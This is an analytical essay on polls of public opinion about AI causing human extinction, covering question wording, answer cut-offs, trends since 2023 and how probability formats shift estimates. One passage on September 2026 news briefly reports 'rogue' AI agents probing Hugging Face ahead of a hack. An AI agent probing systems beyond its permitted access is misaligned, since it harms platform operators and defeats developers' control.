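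Each word in Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" weakens the claim. A respondent could be concerned while giving AI only one chance in a thousand of killing everyone, or while expecting a serious threat that they are sure humanity will defeat. A threat to "civilisation", the word in the Reuters/Ipsos result, is also a weaker claim than a threat to "the human race", because people could survive the collapse of a civilisation. In its headline, the Star changed the belief that AI could threaten civilisation into a statement that AI "threatens humanity's future".

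None of these pollsters appears to have measured the effect of the wording directly by asking one random half of its sample whether AI "could" destroy humanity and the other half whether it "will". The Reuters/Ipsos figure was 15 points higher than YouGov's from the month before, but the two questions differed in several ways. For example, Reuters/Ipsos asked what people believed, while YouGov asked how concerned they were.

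#### "Likely" and "concerned" again

The Yahoo poll's result is harder to explain. The question used "will", and YouGov carried out the interviews, but the result was ten points higher than YouGov's figure from June 2025 and eight points higher than its figure from spring 2026. The gap is probably not due to asking about likelihood instead of concern, because the two kinds of question gave almost the same result for AI in April 2023 (44% and 46%).

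The other statements in the Yahoo poll offer a clue. Android Central lists five, and each one had between 53% and 64% calling it somewhat or very likely:

| Statement about AI | Somewhat or very likely |
|---|---|
| It will be able to perform any intellectual task a human can | 64% |
| It will become so advanced that humans can't control it | 63% |
| It will continue to improve but never surpass human intelligence | 61% |
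| It will help solve problems such as cancer and climate change | 60% |
| It will destroy humanity | 53% |

The second and third shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents thought it likely both that AI would become too intellectually advanced to control and that it would never surpass human intelligence. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, since people can lose control of something less intelligent than they are, but they suggest that many respondents used "somewhat likely" to mean "this might happen". Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which would raise all five figures. Even so, the statement about destroying humanity had the least support.

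#### Naming AI

From February 18 to March 1, 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adults about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race. 41% were concerned, 14% of them very concerned. A month later, 45% were concerned that AI would end the human race.

Logically, the first figure should be at least as high as the second, because the broader question covers AI as well as other technologies, such as nuclear weapons. The four-point gap is small enough to be chance, but the broader question shows no sign of the lead one might expect. Perhaps people do not think of every dangerous technology when they read the word "technology", and a question that names only AI may draw out more concern by giving them something definite to worry about.

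#### Adding a condition

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that half of Americans thought it "very likely" that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if developed without proper safeguards. That is nearly as many as the 53% in the Yahoo poll, which included people who answered "somewhat likely". But significant harm is much less than destruction, and respondents had to assume that proper safeguards were missing, so a person who expects good safeguards could give that answer and still be optimistic about AI.

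### Which answers count as agreement?

The Politico poll can support three different headlines, because 17% called the risk almost certain, 37% called it at least significant, and 63% called it at least moderate. Common Dreams wrote that 63% "fear" AI could end humanity, although a person can see a moderate risk without being afraid. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) makes a stronger claim in its headline, but also reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The remaining 15% or so presumably had no opinion.

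Even the 17% is ambiguous. Some of these people probably thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, while others may have been almost certain only that it *could*. The press reports don't make clear which the question was about.

Sampling error affects the figure far less than the choice of cut-off does. Moving the cut-off from "almost certain" to "moderate" raises the figure by 46 points. The published margin of error is 2.2 points, which matches the standard formula for 2,064 people with no allowance for weighting. If the weights were as uneven as YouGov's, the margin would be about 2.8 points.

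Figures for concern usually combine "very concerned" and "somewhat concerned" answers. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, people who were somewhat concerned made up 27 of the 45 percentage points. Counting only people who were very concerned would cut the British figure from 75% to 29% and Quinnipiac's from 73% to 38%, so neither would be a majority.

#### The option of not answering

In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 18% of respondents chose "not sure", which appeared on screen with the other options. In Quinnipiac's poll, only about 2% gave no opinion. If a pollster does not offer "not sure", some undecided people will pick the nearest answer, which can easily be "somewhat concerned".

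Among people with an opinion, 54% were concerned in YouGov's poll and 74% in Quinnipiac's. Excluding undecided people narrows the gap between the polls from 28 points to 20, so how each poll handled them could explain about eight points of the difference. YouGov's result is a majority only when they are excluded.

#### The political gap

Comparisons between groups also depend on the cut-off. The Express Tribune reports that 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, compared with 60% of those who voted for Donald Trump. According to Landymore, the two groups were equally likely to call this outcome almost certain. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI "very serious". "Risks" there could include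 lost jobs and surveillance, so Democrats may be more worried about AI in general without being much more likely to expect extinction.

### Has concern risen since 2023?

Measuring a change over time requires asking a question with the same wording each time. YouGov's question to Americans is the best available, and the table gives five results from it. MarketingProfs reported the late 2024 result, and YouGov reported the two from 2025.

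| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 46% |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 43% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 45% |

Concern fell ten points after 2023, then rose nine points between late 2024 and spring 2026, ending about where it began. The fall is well outside its margin of error, which is under four points because the first sample was so large. The rise also exceeds its margin of a little over five points. Six points of the rise came between March and June 2025, but those two polls alone would be weak evidence, because chance could produce a change almost that large.

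The question appeared in a different context each time. In April 2023, respondents had just read technology leaders' warning about "profound risks". In spring 2026, the question came last of the 30 that YouGov published, after questions about deepfakes, harmful weapons, conscious machines and whether people would trust AI with decisions about deadly force. Either context could have raised concern. YouGov left another 55 questions out of the 2026 release, and these may also have influenced the answers.

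Opinion almost certainly didn't swing as much as the headline figures, which come from differently worded questions. Those figures were 46% in April 2023, 61% in May 2023, 43% in June 2025, 53% in October 2025, 45% in April 2026 and 73% in September 2026.

Some of the latest increase may still be real. More people have been naming AI without being shown a list, and YouGov's figure for liberals has risen 19 points since 2023. If liberals are between a quarter and a third of American adults, and nobody else's opinion changed, that rise would add five or six points to the national figure. That would bring YouGov's 46% to just over half, still far below 73%.

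### The news in September 2026

Pollsters found the highest American figures during a few weeks of unusual news about AI. A researcher had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accusing it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling on American AI companies to cooperate to slow development. Landymore reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed it. The New York Times covered the essay on September 12, and Public First began interviewing for Politico the next day.

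AI systems that had acted outside their developers' control were also in the news. On the day Politico released its results, The Express Tribune reported that rogue OpenAI agents had probed Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, two months before a major hack. Quinnipiac University said its results followed "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* referred to a series of warnings that week.

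In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders were sincere when they warned that the technology could kill humanity, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. When an AI company's chief executive asks for a slowdown, people who know little about AI have good reason to raise their estimate of the danger.

Without an earlier poll using the same question, it is impossible to tell how much of the 73% is due to the news, but two results suggest that the wording matters more. First, YouGov asked Britons a question similar to Quinnipiac's in December 2025, nine months before the September warnings, and 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. This comparison is only suggestive, because Britons may be more worried than Americans. Second, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac in September that they expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily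 lives, little changed from March. That figure should have risen if the news had made Americans much gloomier about AI in general, though they could have become more afraid of extinction without changing their view of everyday AI.

The policy answers suggest that concern was widespread but often moderate. Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development. 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% preferred to slow down. At least 43% were therefore concerned about a threat to human survival but did not choose a halt. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured a pause and 31% favoured continuing, but that question offered fewer options.

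### Can these polls say anything about AI's rank?

AI-only polls don't directly measure how AI ranks against other threats, however high the figure. Quinnipiac's 73% for AI doesn't show that AI has overtaken nuclear war, even though it is higher than the 66% who were concerned about nuclear weapons in YouGov's April 2023 ratings. YouGov asked about extinction itself, while Quinnipiac asked whether AI could potentially threaten human survival. If Quinnipiac had asked the same question about nuclear weapons, the figure might well have been above 80%.

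The polls are further, indirect evidence that AI's middling rank does not come from most people dismissing the danger. Only 22% dismissed it in the Politico poll. Two YouGov polls from the summer of 2025, which had more comparable wording, support the same conclusion. In late June, 43% were concerned that AI would end the human race, and in mid-August, YouGov (2025) found that 16% chose AI as one of the most likely causes of extinction. If opinion did not change in those seven weeks, at least 27% of Americans, or more than three in five of those who were concerned about AI, did not choose it as one of the most likely causes.

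How people interpret a threat from AI also affects where it would rank. When Quinnipiac University asked people which worried them more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents. Given a list of causes of extinction, some of the first group might choose nuclear war or a pandemic instead of AI. Fewer people would probably choose "AI acting on its own" than "artificial intelligence".

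In June, before the September warnings, about a quarter of registered voters polled by The Argument said extinction because of AI was likely. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a later poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, published on October 8. Its headline results concern the pace of AI development and human control.

None of the September and October 2026 polls described above gives a figure for any other cause of extinction. Chapman University's 2026 survey compares AI only with everyday and political fears. Unless there is a newer one, the most recent poll listing several extinction threats from which Americans could choose AI is YouGov's from September 2025, a year before Amodei's essay.

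## What probability do people give, and how much does it depend on the scale?

Words such as "likely" and "concerned" don't specify how large a chance people have in mind. Asking for a percentage allows a direct comparison between AI and nuclear war, or between the public and experts, but the answers depend heavily on how the pollster asks. In one survey, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5%. When researchers asked the same people again in a different way, the median fell to 1 in 15 million.

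### Likelihood in words

In the April 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities, 9% of American adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for 50 years. The most common answer was "not at all likely" for both periods, at about 66% for 10 years and 46% for 50 years. Older people were less likely than younger people to think there was any chance of extinction.

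A week earlier, YouGov had asked a similar question without a deadline, and 44% called extinction from AI at least somewhat likely (17% very, 27% somewhat), twice the 22% in Rethink Priorities' 50-year question. Some of these people may have been thinking of the distant future, but the answer options probably mattered too. Rethink Priorities let people who saw a remote possibility choose "only slightly likely", which doesn't count towards the 22%. YouGov didn't offer that option, so some people with the same view may have chosen "somewhat likely".

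Rethink Priorities also asked people to guess how many other Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years. People who fear seeming unhinged or naive might misreport their own view, but they have less reason to misreport what they think others believe. Of the respondents, 64% guessed that no more than a fifth of the population held this belief. The median guess was about 13% and the average about 18%, compared with the 9% who said they held it themselves. If the guesses are accurate, between 4% and 9% of adults were hiding this belief. But people may simply overestimate how worried others are, and Rethink Priorities could not tell which explanation was right.

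### Why 1%, 15% and 26% can all be correct

On June 2–3, 2023, Rethink Priorities asked for a number instead. Its estimates for the percentage chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, based on 2,407 American adults, were:

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | about 1% |
| Median (half of adults answer lower, half higher) | 15% |
| Mean (the ordinary average) | 26% |
| Share of adults answering exactly 0% | 13% |

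The distribution behind these figures is lopsided, with many answers close to zero and a long tail of high ones. Suppose ten people answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 60% and 80%. The most common answer is 1%, the median is 15% (halfway between the fifth and sixth answers) and the mean is 25.7%. If the last person had said 100%, the mean would rise by two points, but the median and the most common answer would not change. If the two people who said 1% had said one in a million, the mean would fall by only 0.2 points. The mean therefore depends mostly on the people who give high answers.

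Half of adults answered 15% or less, but the mean across all adults was 26%, so the other half must have averaged at least 37%.

Some of those high answers may be errors. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes an "end-of-scale effect", in which estimates of very small probabilities drift towards 50%. Someone who would say 1% after careful thought can easily answer 30% by mistake, but can't be more than one point too low. People also tend to overestimate the probability of rare events and avoid answers close to 0% or 100%. Averaging many people's estimates does not necessarily remove the bias.

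The tail of high answers may also include people who chose a round number. Someone who has no idea might naturally answer 50%, and GovAI suspected that uncertainty also explained answers in the middle of its 2018 scale. The most common answer in June 2023 was about 1%, so fewer people must have chosen 50%. But a sizeable cluster at 50% would fit the published mean and median as well as a smooth spread of high answers would.

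Americans put the chance of extinction from AI at 26% on average, but the most common answer was 1%. Both figures are accurate and people could use them to support opposing arguments, so Rethink Priorities recommends showing the whole distribution. If there is room for only one figure, the median of 15% is the safest choice, although few people may have given that answer.

Different deadlines could explain much of the gap between the median of 15% by 2100 and the April poll, in which most people said extinction was "not at all likely" within 10 years. If the risk were the same every year, a 15% chance by 2100 would amount to about 10% within 50 years and about 2% within 10, a chance many people would call "not at all likely".

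People also disagree about whether a 15% chance of extinction is high. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger recalled a New York Times podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction. He recalled that when asked whether she meant there was no chance of it, she said the chance was not zero but perhaps 15%.

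### A public survey alongside a forecasting tournament

Karger is research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use predictions. From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters" estimated the chances of various disasters. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events no more than two years away. The institute also asked several hundred members of the public, recruited through Prolific, some of the tournament's questions. According to Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, these respondents were college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States, so they do not represent the population of either country.

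The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100. The experts' figures for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in those subjects. The last column shows the public's answers when the institute asked again and included examples of unlikely events. The dash means Karger did not give a figure.

| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts | Public, first answer | Public, asked again |
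|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 1% | 6% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 2% | – |

The public's first estimates of the probability of extinction from AI and from any cause fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The agreement disappears on other scales. When the institute asked in which year humanity would go extinct, the public's median answer was 2500, compared with about 6300 for the experts and 15,000 for the superforecasters. The public was the most pessimistic of the three groups when it gave a year, in the middle when it gave a percentage, and by far the most optimistic when it answered after seeing the examples. The experts and superforecasters did not answer the version with examples, which might have lowered their estimates too.

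### What changed between 5% and 1 in 15 million?

Karger suspected that people who give a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. So the institute went back to the same respondents and showed them the true probabilities of eight or ten events, some very unlikely. The median estimate for extinction from any cause then fell by a factor of 750,000, and the median for AI by a factor of 600,000.

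Karger's account emphasises the examples, but the answer format also changed, from percentages to odds of the form "1 in X". One reader of the institute's announcement, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), attributed the drop mainly to the new format. Because both changes were made at once, comparing the two medians can't show how much each contributed. Being asked a second time may also have had an effect, because people who answered 5% and then saw a list of tiny probabilities could reasonably infer that the researchers thought their answer was too high.

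#### Do percentages inflate small risks?

The reader who blamed the change of format argued that people mostly see percentages between about 5% and 95%, as in election forecasts, and "1 in X" odds for very unlikely events, such as winning a lottery. A respondent who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might therefore write 1% or 2% in one format and one in several million in the other to mean the same thing. The reader added that 0.1% feels low, while 1 in 1,000 feels high.

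Research on how to present risks supports that last point. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive a "5% chance" as less risky than "1 in 20", although the two are equal. Someone comfortable writing 5% could find "1 in 20" alarming and choose a much larger X. Percentages are also awkward for very small risks, since someone whose answer is 1 in 15 million would have to write 0.0000067%.

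However, the percentage format did not keep all the answers high. In the first version of the survey, the public's median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, so at least half of respondents were willing to write zero or a number very close to it. Their 2% for 2100 may still be inflated, but it cannot be just the smallest percentage that people are willing to write.

#### Did the examples pull the answers down?

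Anchoring is the obvious alternative explanation. A respondent who has just read several tiny probabilities may pick a number in that range without thinking much about extinction.

Karger's team tested this by removing the least likely examples from the list. Several respondents then chose the lowest number that remained, so the examples clearly affected their answers. Karger suggested that these respondents may have been very bad at judging small probabilities, or may have chosen the lowest number only to say that the risk was very low. In the second case, their view of AI might not have changed between versions of the survey, even though their stated probability did.

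This follow-up shows that examples matter to some people, but it doesn't show that the switch to odds made no difference. Another reader of the institute's announcement, who expected the examples to matter more, suggested an experiment to compare the two effects. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (0.0003%). The other would answer in odds after seeing only common events, such as a coin landing on tails (1 in 2) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). The examples would be the stronger influence if the first group gave much lower answers, and the format would be if the second group did. Two further groups, one answering in percentages with common examples and the other in odds with rare ones, would show how large each effect was and whether they reinforced each other.

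#### How a median can fall so far

The median could drop this much, by a factor of 750,000, even if most respondents didn't change their estimates. Suppose that 48 people out of 100 put the chance of extinction at 1 in 15 million and the other 52 put it at 5%. The median is 5%. If five of the 52 switch to 1 in 15 million and everyone else gives the same answer as before, the median falls to 1 in 15 million, but the mean falls only from 2.6% to 2.35%.

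The real answers were presumably more varied than that, and Karger said that people changed their estimates a lot. But when some people consider extinction practically impossible and others give it a few per cent, a modest shift between the two groups can move the median by several orders of magnitude. It would be useful to know how many people changed their answer, and by how much.

The experiment shows that neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million was a settled belief that most respondents held before the survey. It can't show which figure is closer to what they think, or what the true risk is.

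### Does the ranking survive a change of scale?

The ranking of threats could stay the same even if the numbers change enormously, as long as the estimates for all the threats rise or fall together. The two pairs of medians Karger gave are consistent with this. The median for AI was 40% of the median for extinction from any cause in the first version (2% compared with 5%) and 50% in the second (1 in 30 million compared with 1 in 15 million). These ratios are only a rough guide, because the two medians in each pair may come from different people, but the estimated risk from AI relative to the risk from any cause seems to have changed little.

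The tournament offers indirect support. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological threats and nuclear weapons. If the public is similar, some people use larger numbers for everything, and a format that encourages small numbers would lower the estimates for every threat. To check whether AI keeps its rank, we would need the public's second answers for nuclear war and other specific threats.

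The deadline may matter more to AI's rank than the scale does. In the public's first answers, AI and nuclear war tied at 2% by 2100 and at 1% by 2050. For the 2030 deadline, the median was still 1% for nuclear war but only 0.001% for AI. This fits what some people told Rethink Priorities, that AI was "not a threat yet". They could consider AI as dangerous as nuclear war over a lifetime and still rank it far lower for the next few years.

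Nuclear war and AI tied at 2%, whereas nuclear war beat AI by 42% to 4% in the single-choice poll of April 2023. Rounding may explain part of the gap, because people tend to round small percentages to numbers like 1%, 2% and 5%. A respondent who thinks nuclear war is slightly more likely than AI to end humanity might write 2% for both and still choose nuclear war from a list. The polls also used different samples and deadlines. A single-choice question is better at detecting small differences in rank, while a percentage question can show that the second threat is close behind.

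The superforecasters and experts had a clearer order. Both groups gave AI a probability about five times as high as nuclear war's.

### Attempts to measure small probabilities better

In September 2023, the institute set out plans for more reliable methods. Morris (2023) writes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat the probability of very unlikely events as zero, but tend to give such an event too much weight when a researcher asks them to think about it. Any poll on extinction can therefore change the beliefs it is meant to measure.

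The institute proposed asking respondents to compare the likelihood of events instead of inventing a number. A researcher could ask whether extinction from AI is more or less likely than being struck by lightning, then repeat the question with rarer or more common events until the answer changes. But the chosen events could still anchor people's answers, and respondents would need some idea of how rare lightning strikes are. One reader suggested first asking for an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and then narrowing it down, which would not require knowing about lightning.

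Another reader pointed out that the tournament's extinction questions were about a fall in the world's population to 5,000. The reader suspected that many forecasters were instead imagining the death of 99% to 99.99% of humanity, which would leave 80 million to 800,000 people alive. If so, a better numerical scale would not fully correct their estimates, because they would still be estimating the probability of a different event. Separate questions about losses of 90%, 99% and 99.99% would show whether people distinguish between them.

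By September 2024, the institute had begun a large experiment on low and middling probabilities, led by Pavel Atanasov, who works with Karger. The researchers can check accuracy by asking about events whose frequency is known, such as deaths from bee stings, lightning or falling fridges. Rodriguez and Harris report that early results from a few hundred people suggested some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others. Karger cautioned that this might not hold up, and said researchers did not know whether careful thought produces better answers than a quick guess.

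At that point the institute had not repeated the test with reference probabilities on experts or superforecasters. An employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected the reference probabilities to influence them less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that the effect on the public was so large that even a much weaker effect on these groups would matter. If odds and examples lowered the experts' 3% estimate for AI by a factor of only 1,000, it would become about 1 in 33,000.

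Researchers can identify which format brings people closest to the right answer for bee stings and lightning because statistics exist for both. Nobody can make the same check for human extinction, and a format that works well for familiar accidents may work less well for an event that has never happened.

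## Can high stated likelihoods be taken at face value?

Nobody knows the true chance of human extinction, so the simplest way to test people's poll answers is to see whether those answers contradict each other.

### Are the answers consistent?

In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans about human extinction before mentioning any cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. It then asked the same people about each of nine causes, and 46% were concerned about AI ending humanity and 66% about nuclear weapons. It is odd that more people were concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons than about extinction in general, which includes it.

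YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

so a flood caused by an earthquake can't be more likely than a flood. People may make the mistake because the specific event is easier to imagine.

The three-point gap for AI could be due to chance, as could the similar gap between YouGov's 2026 questions about AI and about "a technology". The 23-point gap for nuclear weapons is too large for chance to explain. The contradiction is larger still across all nine causes. Since 83% of respondents were concerned about at least one cause, at least 40% of the sample must have been concerned about a particular cause of extinction without expressing concern about extinction itself.

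The best reply is that naming a cause reminds people of it. Someone who reads "the end of the human race" may think of nothing in particular, then remember nuclear weapons when the pollster mentions them. In that case the 43% is too low, and the 66% could be right. YouGov could have checked this by repeating the general question after asking about the nine causes.

The age breakdown for nuclear weapons is evidence against this reply. Concern about them was presumably about two-thirds in every age group, while concern about extinction in general ranged from 62% among adults under 30 to 29% among those aged 65 or over. The gap was therefore about four points for the youngest adults and 37 for the oldest, who lived through the Cold War and should need the least reminding. Many older people probably told YouGov they were concerned because nuclear weapons worry them, not because they expect everyone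 to die. Concern about AI was close to concern about extinction in general in both groups, at 60% among the youngest and 30% among the oldest.

Strictly, the conjunction rule applies to probabilities, not to concern. YouGov's likelihood figures nearly break it. 51% thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within 1,000 years, while 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to end it. But another 19% were unsure about the next 1,000 years, which would account for the whole gap if all of them thought nuclear weapons were a likely cause.

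The shares of respondents who called each of the nine causes at least somewhat likely add up to 463%, so the average respondent said this of between four and five causes. If world war and nuclear weapons count as a single cause, the average is about four. Because humanity can only go extinct once, a person who calls four causes likely can't consistently give them an average chance of more than 25%, unless the causes work together. For many respondents, "somewhat likely" must have meant a chance of 25% or less.

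### The asteroid benchmark

Unlike most other threats, asteroids have a risk of causing extinction for which there is close to an accepted estimate. Half of YouGov's respondents called extinction by asteroid at least somewhat likely, but Toby Ord's estimate, cited by 80,000 Hours, is one in a million for the next hundred years.

YouGov's article mentions deadlines for extinction in general but none for the individual causes, and neither does the summary by 98 Rock. If respondents had no deadline either, they could defend their answer by saying that a large enough asteroid will arrive eventually. With a constant risk of one in a million per century, the chance of at least one such impact in n centuries is

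1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

This comes to about 1% over a million years and 50% over about 69 million years, roughly the time since the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

So the defence works only for someone who expects humanity to survive everything else for tens of millions of years and never learn to deflect an asteroid. Few respondents seem to have expected humanity to last that long. According to 98 Rock, only 18% thought it would still be here in a million years. Most of those who rated extinction by asteroid as likely probably meant that an asteroid could wipe out humanity, which is true.

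If half the public will call a one-in-a-million risk "likely", then the 44% who said the same of AI may not have had a high probability in mind either. They aren't necessarily wrong about AI, and there is no agreed benchmark to judge them by because specialists' estimates differ widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

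Answers can be high even when a question sets a deadline. In a separate YouGov poll on nuclear weapons, 46% of Americans thought it likely that the United States would get into a nuclear war within 10 years, and 37% thought it unlikely. There has been no nuclear war in the eight decades since 1945. If the chance of one had been 50% in each decade, the chance of avoiding one in all eight would have been 1 in 256. The danger may be greater now than it was for most of that time, but respondents probably meant much less than an even chance by "likely" here too.

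### Do people notice the deadline?

An event has more time to happen in 50 years than in 10, so people who consider the time frame should call more events likely over the longer period.

YouGov's *Dire Political Scenarios* (2022) tested whether high stated likelihoods can be taken at face value. On September 1–4, YouGov asked 1,000 American adult citizens how likely 15 political and economic disasters were in the United States. A random half answered for the next 10 years and the other half for the next 50. The table gives the share who called some of these events at least somewhat likely.

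| Event in the United States | Next 10 years | Next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of superpower status | 50% | 50% |
| Total economic collapse | 47% | 47% |
| Civil war | 37% | 42% |
| Total breakdown of law and order | 37% | 44% |
| Invasion by a foreign country | 31% | 30% |
| Secession of states | 28% | 32% |
| Average of all 15 events | 33% | 35% |

Extending the period from 10 to 50 years raised the average share by two points. The share rose for ten events, stayed the same for four and fell for one. Each half of the sample contained about 500 people, so the margin of error for a difference between the halves is about seven points, and even the largest difference could be due to chance. YouGov concluded that Americans judge most of these events similarly over 10 years and 50 years.

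Some people who gave the same answer for both periods may have had a good reason. Someone who thinks the country is in a crisis that will soon end in either civil war or recovery should give nearly the same answer for 10 years as for 50. This reasoning is harder to apply to an economic collapse or a foreign invasion, which could come at any time.

The experiment didn't cover extinction, which people do seem to consider more likely over longer periods. In the Rethink Priorities poll of April 2023, more than twice as many people thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years as within 10. In YouGov's poll that month, 18% thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within 10 years, compared with 51% within 1,000 years. That increase is reasonable, because even a 1% risk per decade adds up to a 63% risk over 1,000 years.

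The designs may explain the different results. If the same people answered for both deadlines in these two polls, they would almost certainly have noticed the contrast. In the 2022 experiment, each person saw only one deadline and had nothing to compare it with. People can take time into account, but may not do so unless the question draws their attention to it. Most polls on extinction give one deadline or none.

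More recent answers about AI also changed little with the time horizon. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a poll from March 31–April 2, Americans compared AI with professionals at 22 tasks, first at present and then in ten years. Each person rated a random selection of 15. On average, 19% said AI was already better than professionals at a task, and 23% said it would be in ten years. For scientific research, the shares were 26% and 28%. People may expect AI to improve that slowly, or they may have given the second set of questions little separate thought.

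### Why don't people treat extinction as a priority?

In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered American voters, conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of voters called extinction from AI likely but left AI out of their top two. People who believed that AI would probably kill everyone might be expected to care about it more than almost anything else.

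That leaves 2% of voters who both called extinction likely and prioritised AI, or about 7% of those who called it likely. Another 4% prioritised AI without calling extinction likely, or about 5% of the remaining 73%. Rounding makes these figures rough, but voters who expected AI to wipe out humanity were hardly more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue.

One explanation is that the belief is insincere or shallow. Some people may call extinction likely because it sounds like an informed answer, or because they tend to agree with whatever a pollster suggests. Others may half believe it, as they might half believe a horoscope, and never act on it. If many of the 27% were like this, we would expect the two answers to be almost unrelated, as they are.

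Fatalism would produce the same result, because a voter who thinks nobody can stop AI has no reason to make it an election issue. DW's report on the psychologist Matthew Billet's research links beliefs about the end of the world to people's sense of agency when they face war or climate change. But most Americans don't seem to have given up on controlling AI. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 75% wanted more AI regulation, including 48% who wanted much more. Since 45% were concerned about AI ending the human race, at least 20% of the sample were concerned and wanted more regulation. Some of them may have wanted it because of deepfakes or job losses, so fatalism about extinction could be more common than these figures suggest.

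A more convincing explanation is that people think extinction is far off. Only 14% of the people in that poll expected AI to be better than professionals at running a business in ten years' time. Anyone who expects so little of AI in the next decade presumably doesn't expect it to cause extinction until much later, and could sincerely hold that belief while caring more about immediate concerns such as rent.

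Choosing two issues is a stricter test than choosing three causes of extinction, because respondents must weigh AI against more immediate needs, such as prices, healthcare and crime, as well as nuclear war. Americans also gave low priority to preventing extinction from any cause, ranking it sixth out of eight issues in the study by Coleman and colleagues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, the public considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

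Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk motivated people the least in every demographic group, and those about jobs and children had the most potential. They give three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. If the first reason is right, a person could avoid thinking about the warning because they believe it.

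The message test can't distinguish between these reasons, and a message can fail to motivate people who believe it. Nuclear war is also a difficult case for the theory. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about a nuclear attack, changed public opinion, but argue that Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the bombed cities of the Second World War had made that danger familiar. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want the public to pressure governments over AI, although this gives them a reason to find out which messages work.

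Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger will remain theoretical to voters until it affects their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. As evidence, The Argument points out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain compares this with abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans once it happened.

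Distance in time and competing needs can explain much of the gap without assuming that anyone lied, but they explain the comparison between the two groups of voters less well. Even if people expect extinction to be distant, a noticeable number of them should still put AI in their top two, unless they hold the belief weakly. A follow-up question could ask the 27% when they expect extinction. If most said "within 20 years", distance could not explain the gap.

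### Can an hour's discussion change the answer?

A settled belief shouldn't change much from one hour to the next unless the person learns something important. Kestin and Soares tested this by surveying the audience at a public event where they were also the speakers, held at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes. The audience asked questions for another 13.

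Before and after the event, audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven bands, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares matched the before and after answers of 89 of them.

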